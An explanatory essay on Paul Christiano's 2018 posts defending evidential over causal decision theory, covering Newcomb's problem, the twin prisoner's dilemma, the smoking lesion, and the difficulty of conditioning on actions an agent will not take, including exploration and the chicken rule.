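# Paul Christiano's "EDT vs CDT" posts and the problem of conditioning on actions an agent will not take

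## The two posts and the dispute they entered

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. The agent scores how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies each score by the probability of that outcome if it takes a given action, and picks the action with the highest total. Philosophers have disagreed for about half a century over how to interpret "if it takes a given action". Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent should use the probabilities it would hold on learning that it takes the action. Under causal decision theory (CDT), it should use probabilities that reflect only what the action would cause.

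In September 2018 Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, published two short posts about this dispute on his blog, The Sideways View. *EDT vs CDT* (19 September) gives a basic argument for EDT and replies to the most common counterarguments. *EDT vs CDT 2: Conditioning on the impossible* (30 September) takes up an important argument for CDT that the first post left out: an agent that follows EDT may have to condition on an event that cannot happen.

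### Two ways of supposing an action

Write U for utility, E for expected value and a for an action. The two rules are then:

EDT: take the action a with the highest E[U | a]

CDT: take the action a with the highest E[U | do(a)]

The bar in E[U | a] marks a conditional expectation, which is the average value of U over the possibilities in which a happens, weighted by their probabilities. The expression do(a) marks an intervention. One imagines setting the action to a from outside and leaving alone everything that the action does not influence. Over the possible states of the world s, the two quantities come to:

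E[U | a] = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(s | do(a)) × U(a, s)

The utilities are the same in both lines. Only the weights can differ, and in most decisions they agree too. Wolfgang Schwarz, in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, imagines a student who is 90% confident of passing an exam if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun instead; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. Studying comes to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying to 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6. As long as studying causes the whole gap between 90% and 20%, a follower of either theory will study.

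EDT and CDT weight outcomes differently when an action is evidence of something it does not cause. Conditioning on an action, as EDT does, means discarding every possibility in which the agent does something else and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. This makes whatever tends to accompany the action more probable, including things that happened long before it. CDT instead treats the action as an intervention, which does not change the probabilities of past events.

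Schwarz illustrates the contrast between conditioning and intervention by supposing that Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. Someone who conditions on this adds it to everything else she knows, including that Hitler never used such a weapon, and infers that something stopped him, perhaps sabotage. Asking instead what would have happened if the German programme had succeeded is closer to intervention, and leads to the conclusion that Hitler would probably have used the bomb.

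Conditional probabilities follow directly from the agent's existing beliefs, but interventional probabilities, as Schwarz points out, generally depend on the laws of nature and on particular facts about the case. Causal theorists have offered several accounts of interventional probabilities. The philosopher Melissa Fusco, for instance, states CDT in terms of imaging, which moves the probability of each possible world to the most similar world in which the agent performs the act.

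Most people find both rules appealing. It seems odd to let an act change one's estimate of a fact that the act cannot affect. But as Isaacs and Levinstein observe in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024), anyone who wants to know how much utility she would get from an act has reason to look only at worlds in which she performs it, and the probability of the fact in those worlds is its probability conditional on the act.

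### Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and Robert Nozick brought it into philosophy in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it foresaw that the agent would take that box alone. Suppose its forecasts are right 99% of the time, whichever way people choose. The evidential calculation is:

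One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. A CDT agent reasons that the money is either already in the opaque box or not. If q is its credence that the box is full, taking one box is worth q × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is $1,000 better for every q between 0 and 1, so the predictor's accuracy doesn't affect the CDT agent's choice. It does affect the EDT agent's choice, but the threshold is low. With these payoffs, the EDT agent is indifferent at 50.05% accuracy and takes one box at anything higher.

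Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss in *The Philosophical Quarterly* the familiar complaint that followers of CDT tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money. Two-boxers reply that one-boxers were lucky to be offered better options. A one-boxer who faced a full box could have taken $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. Two-boxers also appeal to an imaginary friend who can see into the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She would advise taking both boxes whatever she saw. It does pay to be the kind of agent that takes one box, but the two sides dispute whether that makes one-boxing the rational act.

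EDT also has an awkward consequence here, which Schwarz credits to Brian Skyrms. Suppose the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless the agent pays $100,000. An agent that has seen the contents will take both boxes under either theory, and a good predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. If the 99% accuracy carries over to this version, the EDT agent pays, because it expects $890,000 from paying to stay ignorant and $11,000 from refusing.

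A prisoner's dilemma between identical programs has the same structure as this puzzle but needs no predictor, so the fact that nobody meets such a predictor is not a reason to set the puzzle aside. Two prisoners decide separately whether to confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. Now let the players be two copies of one deterministic program, running on separate machines with the same input, so that both always make the same move. An EDT program's expected sentence is one year if it stays silent and five if it confesses, so it stays silent. A CDT program treats its copy's move as something it cannot influence. If q is now the probability that the copy confesses, confessing saves an expected 1 + 2q years. This is positive for every q, so the program confesses, and two CDT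 programs each serve five years instead of the one year that two EDT programs would each serve.

The copies need not be exact. Schwarz considers a human partner who is 80% likely to make the same choice. The expected sentence is then 2.4 years for silence and 4 years for confession. Under EDT, silence is the better choice whenever the chance of matching choices is above two in three.

Christiano discussed this kind of case in a later post, *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*. He wrote that an EDT agent with an identical copy would be inclined to say that the logical facts about its decision "cause" physical facts elsewhere, such as the copy's move. A CDT agent would say to ignore the correlation.

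### When the agent is part of the world

In most textbook cases, the agent is outside the world it reasons about and chooses from a list of options using a set of probabilities. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, whose work *Alignment Newsletter 31* summarises, use the term "embedded agent" for an agent that is part of the environment in which it acts. Such an agent's model of the world has to include itself. Its decision procedure is a fact about that world, and other things in the world, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's forecast, can depend on it.

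Christiano writes that any causal diagram that covers his decision will contain him and all the computation that goes into the decision, so it will be much too large for him to reason about explicitly. One reader objected that no decision theory in practical use puts the agent inside the diagram. Christiano replied by asking what EDT would even be if the agent were left out, since almost all the philosophical argument between EDT and CDT involves inferences about the process that generates the decision. Newcomb's problem supports him, because the 99% figure is useful only to an agent that regards its own choice as the output of something a predictor could have studied.

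An agent that models itself may also be able to predict itself. Take a deterministic program that can read its own source code and has time to work through it. It might conclude, before it acts, that it will take both boxes. It then gives two-boxing probability 1 and one-boxing probability 0. To apply EDT it still needs a value for one-boxing, and the usual definition of conditional probability is a ratio:

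P(X | A) = P(X and A) / P(A)

This ratio is defined even when A is very unlikely. If A has probability 0.001, and X and A together have probability 0.0009, then P(X | A) is 0.9. But if P(A) is 0, then P(X and A) is also 0, and 0/0 is undefined. The $990,000 in the evidential calculation depended on a 0.99 probability that the opaque box is full given that the agent takes only that box. If the agent is certain to take both boxes, the ratio is undefined and can't supply that probability. The causal calculation still works, because q is an unconditional credence.

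Schwarz says one advantage of EDT is that it relies on probabilistic independence, which is much better understood than causal independence. His definition of probabilistic independence requires the event one conditions on to have a probability above zero. When an agent is sure of its choice, every other option fails this requirement.

Jessica Taylor made this point in a comment on Christiano's first post, which she quotes in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* (2018). Her example was the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent chooses between a 5 dollar and a 10 dollar bill. If the agent is sure it will take the 5, it may never find out that the 10 is better. She saw CDT as having an advantage because it always gives a defined answer.

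A deterministic program's code and input mathematically determine its output, so supposing that it takes a different action means supposing a contradiction. Such suppositions are called logical counterfactuals, or counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that a decision theory for generally intelligent agents embedded in their environments needs an account of them.

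### Christiano's two axes

Christiano's defence of EDT commits him to a position on only one of two questions that people often conflate. In a 2019 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he pictured the two questions as the axes of a box, one running from causal to evidential and the other from updating to updateless. A person can hold any combination. He said it was a mistake to see a single line running from CDT through EDT to updateless decision theory (UDT), which holds that one should follow the policy that looks best from the standpoint one had before making any observations. He placed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *Timeless Decision Theory*, at the causal and updateless corner.

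Derek Parfit's case of a traveller stranded in the desert shows why the updateless axis matters. A driver who is good at predicting what people will do finds her and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him once they arrive. By the time she reaches the cash machine she is already safe, so paying gains her nothing. If she takes her safe arrival as given, CDT and EDT both favour keeping the money. But the driver would probably have left behind a traveller who reasons that way. An updateless traveller pays, because paying looked like the best policy from the desert.

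Christiano described the dispute over updating as largely semantic. He thought there was little left to argue about if the question is which decision theory to build into an AI. He hoped no one believed one should build an AI that uses CDT, and he thought causal decision theorists would themselves advise against it because building such a machine has bad consequences. Their reasoning would presumably be that a designer who expects predictors to study the machine can cause more favorable predictions by building one that takes a single box. He thought the remaining disagreement was about which questions are interesting and how to use a word like "right".

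He was partly guessing at what philosophers would say, and he acknowledged that they do not think much about the question. The agreement he expected is also limited, because a designer who follows CDT has a causal reason to please predictors who will examine the machine later, but none to please a predictor who made its forecast before the design existed.

Christiano claimed no such convergence on the causal-evidential axis. He estimated that CDT was the majority position in philosophy, though not an overwhelming one. He thought a modest majority of people, if polled, would cooperate with a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, and that nearly everyone who had considered the matter was fairly uncertain. The two posts of September 2018 concern this axis, and updateless agents face the same choice between the causal and evidential approaches. An updateless agent compares whole policies instead of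 single actions, but it still has to value policies it will not adopt, and it can do that by conditioning on them or by intervening.

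## Christiano's argument for evidential reasoning

The core of the first post is what Christiano called a basic argument for EDT. Abram Demski, who later tried to turn it into a formal result about betting, refers to it as the "simple argument". Someone must choose between two options, L and R:

1. Her deliberation can end in only two ways. Either she picks L or she picks R.
2. If she picks L, she expects the distribution of outcomes P(outcome | L). If she picks R, she expects P(outcome | R).
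3. In picking between L and R she is therefore picking between these two distributions, so she should take the action a with the higher E[U | a].
4. Neither choice leads her to expect the distribution under intervention, P(outcome | do(L)) or P(outcome | do(R)), so that distribution has no special claim to guide her.

Newcomb's problem shows why the last step matters. Under CDT, an agent who thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty values taking both boxes at $501,000. But when asked how much money she will have if she takes both, she will answer $11,000. She uses the larger figure to decide, but she doesn't expect to receive that amount from either choice.

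A causal theorist can grant the first two steps, at least when both options have some probability. The dispute is over whether choosing an action amounts to choosing between the two conditional distributions. Let k stand for the facts that the action cannot influence, such as the contents of the opaque box. Then:

EDT: E[U | a] = Σ P(k | a) × E[U | a, k]

CDT: E[U | do(a)] = Σ P(k) × E[U | a, k]

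In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours taking one box by $979,000. The opaque box has a 0.99 probability of being full given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. That difference is worth $980,000 in expectation, but one-boxing means giving up the $1,000 in the transparent box. The causal theorist says that only the $1,000 depends on the choice. Taking one box would be good news about the opaque box, but it would not put any money there. On this view, evidential theorists confuse what the agent will expect after choosing with what she brings about by choosing.

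A defender of EDT can point out that the CDT agent's P(k) is an average over her own possible choices. If she thinks she will take both boxes with probability 0.9, her credence that the opaque box is full is 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108, and it falls towards 0.01 as she becomes surer of taking both. So the probability she holds fixed under CDT is partly a forecast of what she will do. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts this "decision dependence" as a natural consequence of CDT and uses it to defend the theory. The dependence makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, where CDT recommends taking both boxes whatever her credence.

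The claim that the agent is choosing between conditional distributions is very close to EDT itself. Someone who judges acts by what they cause is given no independent reason to accept it. The argument is better read as a challenge to defenders of CDT, who have to explain why a choice should depend on probabilities that the agent will give up as soon as she has chosen.

### CDT as a special case of EDT

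Christiano's first post also described CDT as a very special case of EDT, in which the agent's action is independent of the other things she cares about. If the action carries no information about k, then P(k | a) equals P(k) and the two formulas above coincide. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box based on a fair coin toss, EDT values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000, so it recommends taking both.

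*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* traces the split between EDT and CDT to how one sets up a decision table, with acts as rows and states of the world as columns. The states must be independent of the acts, probabilistically for EDT and causally for CDT. When they are independent in both senses, both theories can use the same table.

Some philosophers would extend the special case much further. Schwarz reports in *A dutch book against CDT?* that they think a deliberating agent should regard her acts as evidentially independent of the past. An EDT agent who did so would take both boxes, since the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty before she chose. But she would have to ignore the predictor's record when considering her own case, and it is hard to see what would justify this apart from a prior commitment to the causal verdict.

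Demski accepts Christiano's description but says that EDT is equally a very special case of CDT, one in which every probabilistic relationship that remains after conditioning on what the agent knows is also causal. He usually prefers this view. His notion of CDT allows many kinds of counterfactual, including logical ones, and EDT adds the claim that they are correct only when they match the conditional probabilities. Both descriptions are accurate, but Christiano's starts from the agent's probabilities rather than from counterfactuals, and treats causal independence as a pattern those probabilities sometimes show.

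### The smoking lesion

The most common complaint about EDT is that it confuses correlation with causation. The overview *Causal decision theories* describes EDT as the accidental result of writing down expected utility in the most obvious way, and says that CDT gained acceptance because people criticized the policies this formula implied. Its example is a parasite, often carried by cats, that makes people enjoy petting cats. The smoking lesion is an older example with the same structure. In this hypothetical world, smoking is harmless, but some people have a lesion that causes both cancer and a craving to smoke.

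Take 1,000 people, half of whom have the craving. For simplicity, everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does.

| Group | People | With the lesion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| Craving, abstains | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| No craving, smokes | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| No craving, abstains | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| All smokers | 500 | 330 | 66% |
| All abstainers | 500 | 120 | 24% |

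Smoking is worth 10 to anyone who does it and cancer costs 100. An agent who conditions only on her action looks at the last two rows:

Smoke: 10 − 0.66 × 100 = −56

Abstain: 0 − 0.24 × 100 = −24

She abstains, although abstaining doesn't protect her. A CDT agent uses the overall cancer rate of 45% for both options, which gives −35 for smoking and −45 for abstaining, so she smokes.

But the first agent has ignored the fact that she knows whether she has the craving. If she has it, her risk is 80% whether she smokes or not, so smoking comes to −70 and abstaining to −80. If she lacks it, her risk is 10% either way, so smoking comes to 0 and abstaining to −10. In both cases EDT recommends smoking, by the same margin of 10 as CDT. The craving screens off smoking from the lesion, which means that once she knows whether she has the craving, her choice carries no further information about the lesion.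 Philosophers call this the tickle defence, because the agent can notice the craving, like a tickle, before she acts.

The defence works only if the lesion affects her choice through things she can observe. If it also weakened her will at the last moment without her noticing, some correlation would remain after she had taken the craving into account. The statistics may also not apply to her. If everyone followed EDT with the same preferences and information, they would all make the same choice, and the data would show no correlation between smoking and the lesion. Demski therefore finds it hard to justify the smoking lesion as a situation that an EDT or CDT agent could be in. He adds that a defender of CDT might reply that a decision theory has to give good advice to many kinds of agent, including ones that have not followed it so far.

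*Smoking Lesion Steelman* treats the original problem as ill-posed and tries to repair it. Its agents cannot see their own source code, and the part of each agent that models the world has no access to the agent's utility function. Such an agent has no tickle to notice and may learn what it wants only from its own choices, so those choices can still be evidence about the lesion. People find this hard to imagine because they feel their own cravings. Abstaining looks less foolish for someone who could learn her motives only from her decisions, so the repaired case is a weaker counterexample to EDT than the original seemed to be.

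Screening off also means that EDT recommends one-boxing less often than its reputation suggests. Demski points out that an EDT agent can regard something as correlated with its action only if that thing carries information about the action that the agent doesn't already have. Suppose the predictor relies on a personality test, and the agent remembers its answers and knows how the predictor scored them. The agent can then work out the prediction, so it learns nothing new about the opaque box from its choice and takes both boxes. With a perfect predictor, an agent that is still unsure of its choice can't remove the correlation this way, and EDT recommends taking only the opaque box.

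### Causality for an evidential decision theorist

In *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist*, Christiano gave a general version of this reply. He argued that causal structure shows up in an agent's beliefs as a pattern of statistical relationships, and that EDT can use this pattern directly. He was responding to the objection that a theory with no role for causality cannot be right, because the difference between correlation and causation matters a great deal in practice.

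A causal diagram is a set of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. The arrows imply which variables carry information about which others. If a boiler fault lowers the pressure and low pressure sets off an alarm, someone who has read the pressure gauge learns nothing more about the fault from the alarm. If rain and a sprinkler can each wet a lawn, the two may be unrelated in general, but someone who sees a wet lawn and learns that the sprinkler was off will think rain more likely. Christiano says that, for an evidential decision theorist, relationships of this kind are all there is to causality, or at least all that matters for decisions.

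Suppose an agent is making a decision X in order to raise some quantity Y, and let Z be all the inputs to the decision. X and Y can be correlated because X affects Y. They can also be correlated because something upstream of X affects Y by another route, as the lesion does. In a causal diagram, every such upstream connection reaches X through one of its inputs, so fixing the inputs blocks it. Only the effect of X on Y is left:

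E[Y | X = x, Z = z] = E[Y | do(X = x), Z = z]

An EDT agent that knows its inputs will then make the same choice as a CDT agent with the same diagram. It can also delete everything upstream of X from the diagram without changing its decision. Christiano considers this especially valuable because the deleted part contains the agent's own decision-making, which it could never model in full.

Christiano concludes that EDT and CDT agree under two conditions. The agent's beliefs must satisfy the conditional independencies that its causal model implies, and it must evaluate "I make decision X after receiving inputs Z" instead of just "I make decision X". The agent who ignores her craving violates the second condition. One commenter, defending Christiano's view, noted that CDT is more robust to this mistake, because a CDT agent who forgets about the craving still smokes.

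Identical agents violate the condition about beliefs. Christiano uses an example from Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory*, in which two calculators far apart work on the same multiplication. An observer may know how each calculator works and which keys someone pressed, but not have worked out the product. In a diagram of the physical events, the two displays are independent given what she knows. But she still expects them to match, and she can learn what one shows by reading the other. Her beliefs fit the diagram only if it includes the product, as a logical fact with an arrow to each display.

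Two copies of a program are in the same position. If the diagram includes the output of their shared computation, an agent considering a change to that output will expect both copies to change, and it will stay silent in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Christiano regards his treatment as essentially the same as Yudkowsky's, though Yudkowsky started from causal decision theory. He thinks the main practical difference between the theories is that causal theorists have to settle what causality is, and so split into many camps, whereas EDT has one answer that also covers logical facts and universes with very different laws. He also suspects that people developed the concept of causality to make decisions, which would explain why a definition built for decisions fits it so well.

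*Position* (2025) defends a related view in statistics, that probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference. Its example considers how bad a headache is at first, how much aspirin the patient takes and how long the headache lasts. If people with worse headaches take more aspirin, a comparison that ignores initial severity could make aspirin look harmful. The paper proposes writing down a joint probability distribution over everything relevant. This supports Christiano's claim that conditioning can answer causal questions, but someone still has to decide what goes into the distribution.

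Several readers thought that Christiano had brought in causal information without admitting it. One objected that causal and statistical diagrams are different kinds of object. The chains A → B → C and A ← B ← C imply the same conditional independencies, yet they make opposite claims about what causes what. Christiano granted this but did not see its relevance once the diagram includes the decision. Compare:

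decision → A → B → C

decision → A ← B ← C

The decision is correlated with C in the upper diagram but not in the lower one, because there A is a common effect of the decision and B. An agent can therefore use its probabilities to tell the two diagrams apart. It cannot always use them to tell a decision that causes A from one that shares a hidden cause with A, so the argument requires the agent to know its inputs. Another commenter concluded that the agent must already have some causal knowledge, since a joint distribution does not specify which variables are inputs to the decision. A defender replied that the inputs are just the agent's observations and its policy, and that no decision theory can do without those.

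A further comment raises a more serious problem for the derivation, though its writer thought the post's main point survived. Christiano had suggested that an EDT agent will want to use any shortcut that gives the same answer as conditioning on all of Z. The commenter called this "wrong or at least badly incomplete", because an agent may lack introspective access to parts of Z. An agent using the shortcut ignores correlations that run through Z, but it has no real reason to ignore them if it does not know the values in Z. The commenter thought it safe to condition on the fact that a particular algorithm produces X, but very messy to describe algorithms that take facts as inputs without knowing them. The repaired smoking lesion exploits this weakness in the derivation. Christiano's result covers ordinary decisions by agents with good self-knowledge, but the philosophical dispute is largely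 about other cases.

In a more practical case, a voter uses a prediction market to decide whether to support a policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the government adopts the policy, so the prices are conditional on the politicians' decision rather than the voter's. If governments tend to pass a stimulus when they privately expect a recession, the prices may link it with high unemployment even if the stimulus creates jobs. The voter's support is not evidence of what the politicians know, so she should not use the market's figure as her own conditional expectation.

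### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidential theorists also have a familiar argument from results. One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer, so if causal theorists are so rational, why aren't they rich? *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024) quotes a careful version from Arif Ahmed and Huw Price, who argue that the average return to one-boxing is higher, that everyone can see this, and that CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

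This argument is much like the simple argument. E[U | a] estimates the average payoff of people who do a, provided the agent is typical of them. A causal theorist who denies that she is choosing between conditional expectations will therefore also deny that she is choosing between average payoffs. She can give the two-boxers' reply, which Schwarz also gives, that the predictor offers evidential choosers the better options.

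In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz adds that decision theorists have long accepted that it can be better to be irrational, and blackmail is one of his examples. Someone known to expose blackmailers, even when paying them would harm him less, may never receive a demand. This disposition benefits him, but it does not follow that exposing a blackmailer would be rational if a demand came. The evidentialist can answer that Newcomb's problem is different because the one-boxer profits when she acts on her disposition.

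Weatherson objects more directly that, for almost any two theories, there are cases where the first does better on average and cases where the second does. In the smoking lesion, the crude form of EDT does worse. If the lesion is equally common among followers of both theories, 45% of each group gets cancer. The abstainers, who follow EDT, average −45, while the smokers, who follow CDT, average −35. An evidentialist can reply that the abstainers were wrong to ignore their cravings. Weatherson's own case involves a series of choices, and in it EDT predictably does worse than CDT. If EDT has higher average returns in one problem and CDT in another, then comparing their returns in Newcomb's problem cannot settle which theory is right.

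Isaacs and Levinstein object to the argument on different grounds. The philosopher David Lewis said that EDT recommends an irrational policy of managing the news and "commends the ostrich as rational". They think Lewis was right but chose the wrong example in Newcomb's problem. Functional decision theory, which evaluates the possible outputs of an agent's decision procedure, also recommends taking one box, and any flaw in that theory is unrelated to hiding from bad news. They offer a new case in which an agent following EDT mismanages the news, and argue that it also exposes a flaw in "Why ain'cha rich?"

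The EDT agent that pays the predictor not to reveal what is in the opaque box illustrates the worry. Agents who pay end up much richer on average than agents who refuse, so paying is the right choice if we judge decisions by wealth. But the payment doesn't change what is in the box, and anyone who thinks it foolish to pay that price to stay ignorant has a reason to distrust this test.

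## Conditioning on an action the agent will not take

Jessica Taylor used the 5-and-10 problem to argue for the zero-probability objection. Her agent is a program that knows its own source code and runs in a deterministic universe. Its model of the world gives probability 1 to its taking the $5 bill rather than the $10 bill.

If the program's model gives taking the 10 probability zero, conditioning on that action yields "complete garbage", as Taylor put it in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*. But the program still needs a number to compare with 5. If it is written to return 0 when it divides by zero, it rates the 10 at 0 and takes the 5, as its model predicted, so it never finds an error to correct. With a default of 100, it would have taken the 10 and its model would have been wrong. A model that rules out taking the 10 can therefore be accurate as long as the default happens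 to be below 5.

Taylor also described the problem as one of self-reference. A fully Bayesian EDT agent has to construct every possible world and then condition on its action, but each world contains a copy of the agent doing the same thing. This loops forever unless something picks out a fixed point, meaning a set of beliefs and a choice that are consistent with each other. The 5-and-10 problem has at least two fixed points. In one, the agent always takes the 10 and believes that taking the 5 would lead to something bad. In the other, it always takes the 5 and believes the same about taking the 10. The EDT formula does not favour the first over the second.

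CDT avoids the loop, at least where no predictors or other agents are involved. Each world that a CDT agent imagines contains a running copy of the agent, but the intervention sets the action regardless of what the copy outputs, so the model doesn't need to include it. The agent values the 10 at 10 and takes it.

The drawback is that CDT evaluates the other option in a strange imagined world. If the program always takes the 10, a world in which it takes the 5 breaks a physical law, and that violation could have consequences of its own. Taylor later gave the example of a demon that searches for violations of physics and destroys the universe if it finds one. No violation ever occurs, so the demon should make no difference. But a CDT agent that is sure of taking the 5 has to imagine a violation to evaluate the 10, so it takes the 5 because it expects that the demon would otherwise destroy the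 universe.

Taylor concluded that both theories have trouble with actions the agent will not take, though she saw an advantage in CDT because its answer is always defined. That advantage may not hold in every case. Schwarz discusses Arif Ahmed's example of a bet that an agent accepts by raising their hand and that pays out if the past causes them to lower it. Schwarz formulates CDT in terms of supposing that an act takes place, and he thinks the theory may give no answer in this case because the supposition is undefined.

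### Why an evidential agent needs the missing number

The objection, which Christiano took up in his second post, also limits his later argument that an EDT agent agrees with a CDT agent once it conditions on all the inputs to its decision. If the decision is deterministic, the inputs fix the action and give every other action probability zero. In that case, the self-knowledge that protects an EDT agent in the smoking lesion problem also prevents it from evaluating the alternatives. A commenter on *What is causality to an evidential decision theorist* accordingly said that the equivalence holds only for actions that have some chance of happening.

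Another commenter asked why actions that never happen should count against a decision theory, since probability theory routinely ignores events of probability zero. The reply was that an agent has to work out what an action would be worth before deciding against it. This seems right, because EDT compares options and needs a value for both the 5 and the 10 to recommend the 10.

The problem can arise without determinism or access to source code. Pruss (2026), in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, derives it from rationality alone. Suppose E[U | A] is greater than E[U | B]. A perfectly rational agent that follows EDT then has no chance of doing B, so P(B) is 0 and E[U | B] is undefined, even though the agent was supposed to reject B by comparing E[U | B] with E[U | A].

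One can object that the agent's own credence in B need not be zero while it is deliberating, because it has not yet made the comparison. This helps only an agent that doesn't already know how its deliberation will end.

Pruss considers a simpler reply, that real agents are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing badly, but is dissatisfied with it for two reasons. First, someone offered a donut or a year of torture may think she has no chance of choosing the torture, yet her choice of the donut seems a model of rationality. Second, according to a theorem of I. J. Good's, as usually interpreted, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has at least as high an expected value as one made with less, under some independence conditions. This is false of imperfect agents, who may misuse what they learn, so the theorem applies only to the perfectly rational agents that EDT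 has trouble describing. Pruss suspects that the theorem could be restated for imperfect agents that approach perfection, but would prefer not to have to do this.

### Small probabilities, good and bad

The problem seems to vanish as soon as the agent gives the 10 any chance. Let e be the probability that it deliberately takes the 10. Those cases contribute 10 × e to its expected winnings, and dividing by their probability gives:

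E[U | takes the 10] = 10e / e = 10

The estimate is 10 whether e is one in a hundred or one in a trillion, and it becomes 0/0 only at e = 0. Taylor noticed that this makes the bad fixed point extremely unstable, since the slightest doubt about taking the 5 gives the agent a perfect estimate for the 10.

But the reason the agent might take the 10 matters. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes an agent that is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. If this agent learned that it had taken the better action, it would conclude that the rays had compromised it and would pay a significant sum to be reset. So it may rate the better action as worse.

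To put numbers on the case, suppose that a malfunction has probability m, makes the agent take the 10, and does 20 dollars' worth of damage. If the agent never takes the 10 in any other way, then:

E[U | takes the 10] = (10 − 20)m / m = −10

The agent takes the 5 and correctly believes that only a malfunction would make it take the 10. Making m smaller does not change this. A CDT agent does better here because it holds the probability of a malfunction at m for both options. It compares 10 − 20m with 5 − 20m and takes the 10.

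If the agent might take the 10 either deliberately or through a malfunction, the two sources mix:

E[U | takes the 10] = 10 − 20 × m / (e + m)

The estimate is above 5 only when e is more than three times m. As both probabilities shrink to zero, the estimate stays at 8 if e remains nine times as large as m, and at 0 if the two remain equal. One commenter on Christiano's later post proposed adding random noise to the agent's actions and letting the noise go to zero. The commenter saw a serious obstacle only if the answer depended on the procedure, which seemed unlikely. In the malfunction case, the answer does depend on the procedure.

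The tickle defence suggests another solution, in which the agent first checks that it is working properly and conditions on the result. This removes the misleading correlation. But if the agent takes the 10 only when it malfunctions, this also rules out every possibility in which it takes the 10, so conditioning on that action gives 0/0 again.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that EDT's real problem is its use of conditional distributions to evaluate actions, rather than the fact that some conditionals are undefined. A conditional distribution describes what would in fact lead the agent to take an action, which can be irrelevant to what the action would achieve. On their diagnosis, a repair has to assign a value to an action of probability zero, and that value has to reflect what the action would achieve.

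### Exploration and the chicken rule

The most direct fix is exploration, in which the agent takes every action with at least some small probability. Designers of learning systems already use it for a different reason, since a system that never tries an option cannot learn what it yields. In the 5-and-10 problem, an agent that normally takes the $10 but explores by taking the $5 in 1% of cases loses only 5 cents on average.

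In other cases, exploration can do enormous harm. An agent that explored between the donut and the year of torture at the same rate would choose torture one time in a hundred. Abram Demski imagines doors of a certain shade of red that may conceal monsters able to destroy the universe, where the only way to find out is to open one. An agent that explores will eventually open such a door, but if it refuses to, it may never learn that the doors are safe.

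Exploration also gives the agent estimates of what happens when it explores, which may differ from what happens when it takes the same action by choice. As *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* notes, a troll who punishes exploration can fool learning agents that do not reason logically. If the troll fines the agent 20 dollars whenever it takes the 10 as an experiment, the arithmetic is the same as in the malfunction case. The post regards such a problem as unfair to the agent.

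The twin prisoner's dilemma shows the same effect without a troll. Suppose two copies of a program normally stay silent, but each confesses with probability 0.01 based on the roll of a private die. A copy that confesses in this way learns almost nothing about the other, which is still 99% likely to be silent. Its expected sentence is 0.05 years if it confesses and 1.07 years if it stays silent, so EDT now recommends confessing. If the copies normally confess and explore silence, the expected sentences are 4.95 years for confessing and 7.93 for staying silent, so EDT again recommends confessing. Private randomness has broken the correlation that made EDT cooperate. If both copies read the same die, their moves always match, so each gets one year for silence or five for confessing, and EDT recommends silence. Exploration can therefore change the verdict in cases where EDT and CDT disagree,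 and the verdict depends on how the designer sets up the exploration.

The "chicken rule", which needs no random trials, is for agents that choose by searching for proofs about what their actions lead to. One of the two formal theories that Soares and Fallenstein discuss in their work on counterpossibles relies on proof search. For agents that search for proofs, the counterpart of 0/0 is the rule of ordinary logic that "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. An agent that proves it will not take the $10 can then prove both that taking the $10 yields $10 and that it yields nothing.

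Under the chicken rule, the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that action. Any such proof would therefore have a false conclusion. If the agent's axioms prove only truths, it will never find such a proof, so its proofs will not rule out any action. One reader of Taylor's post described this as in effect blackmailing the world model, which can stay sound only by not ruling out taking the 10.

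The threat works because proof systems are incomplete. It may be true that the agent will take the 10 and not the 5, but the agent cannot prove it beforehand. An agent that could ask for the exact probability of its own action would face a version of the liar paradox. Suppose it takes an action if and only if its probability of doing so is zero. If the probability is zero, it takes the action, so the probability was not zero, and if the probability is above zero, it does not take the action, so the probability was zero.

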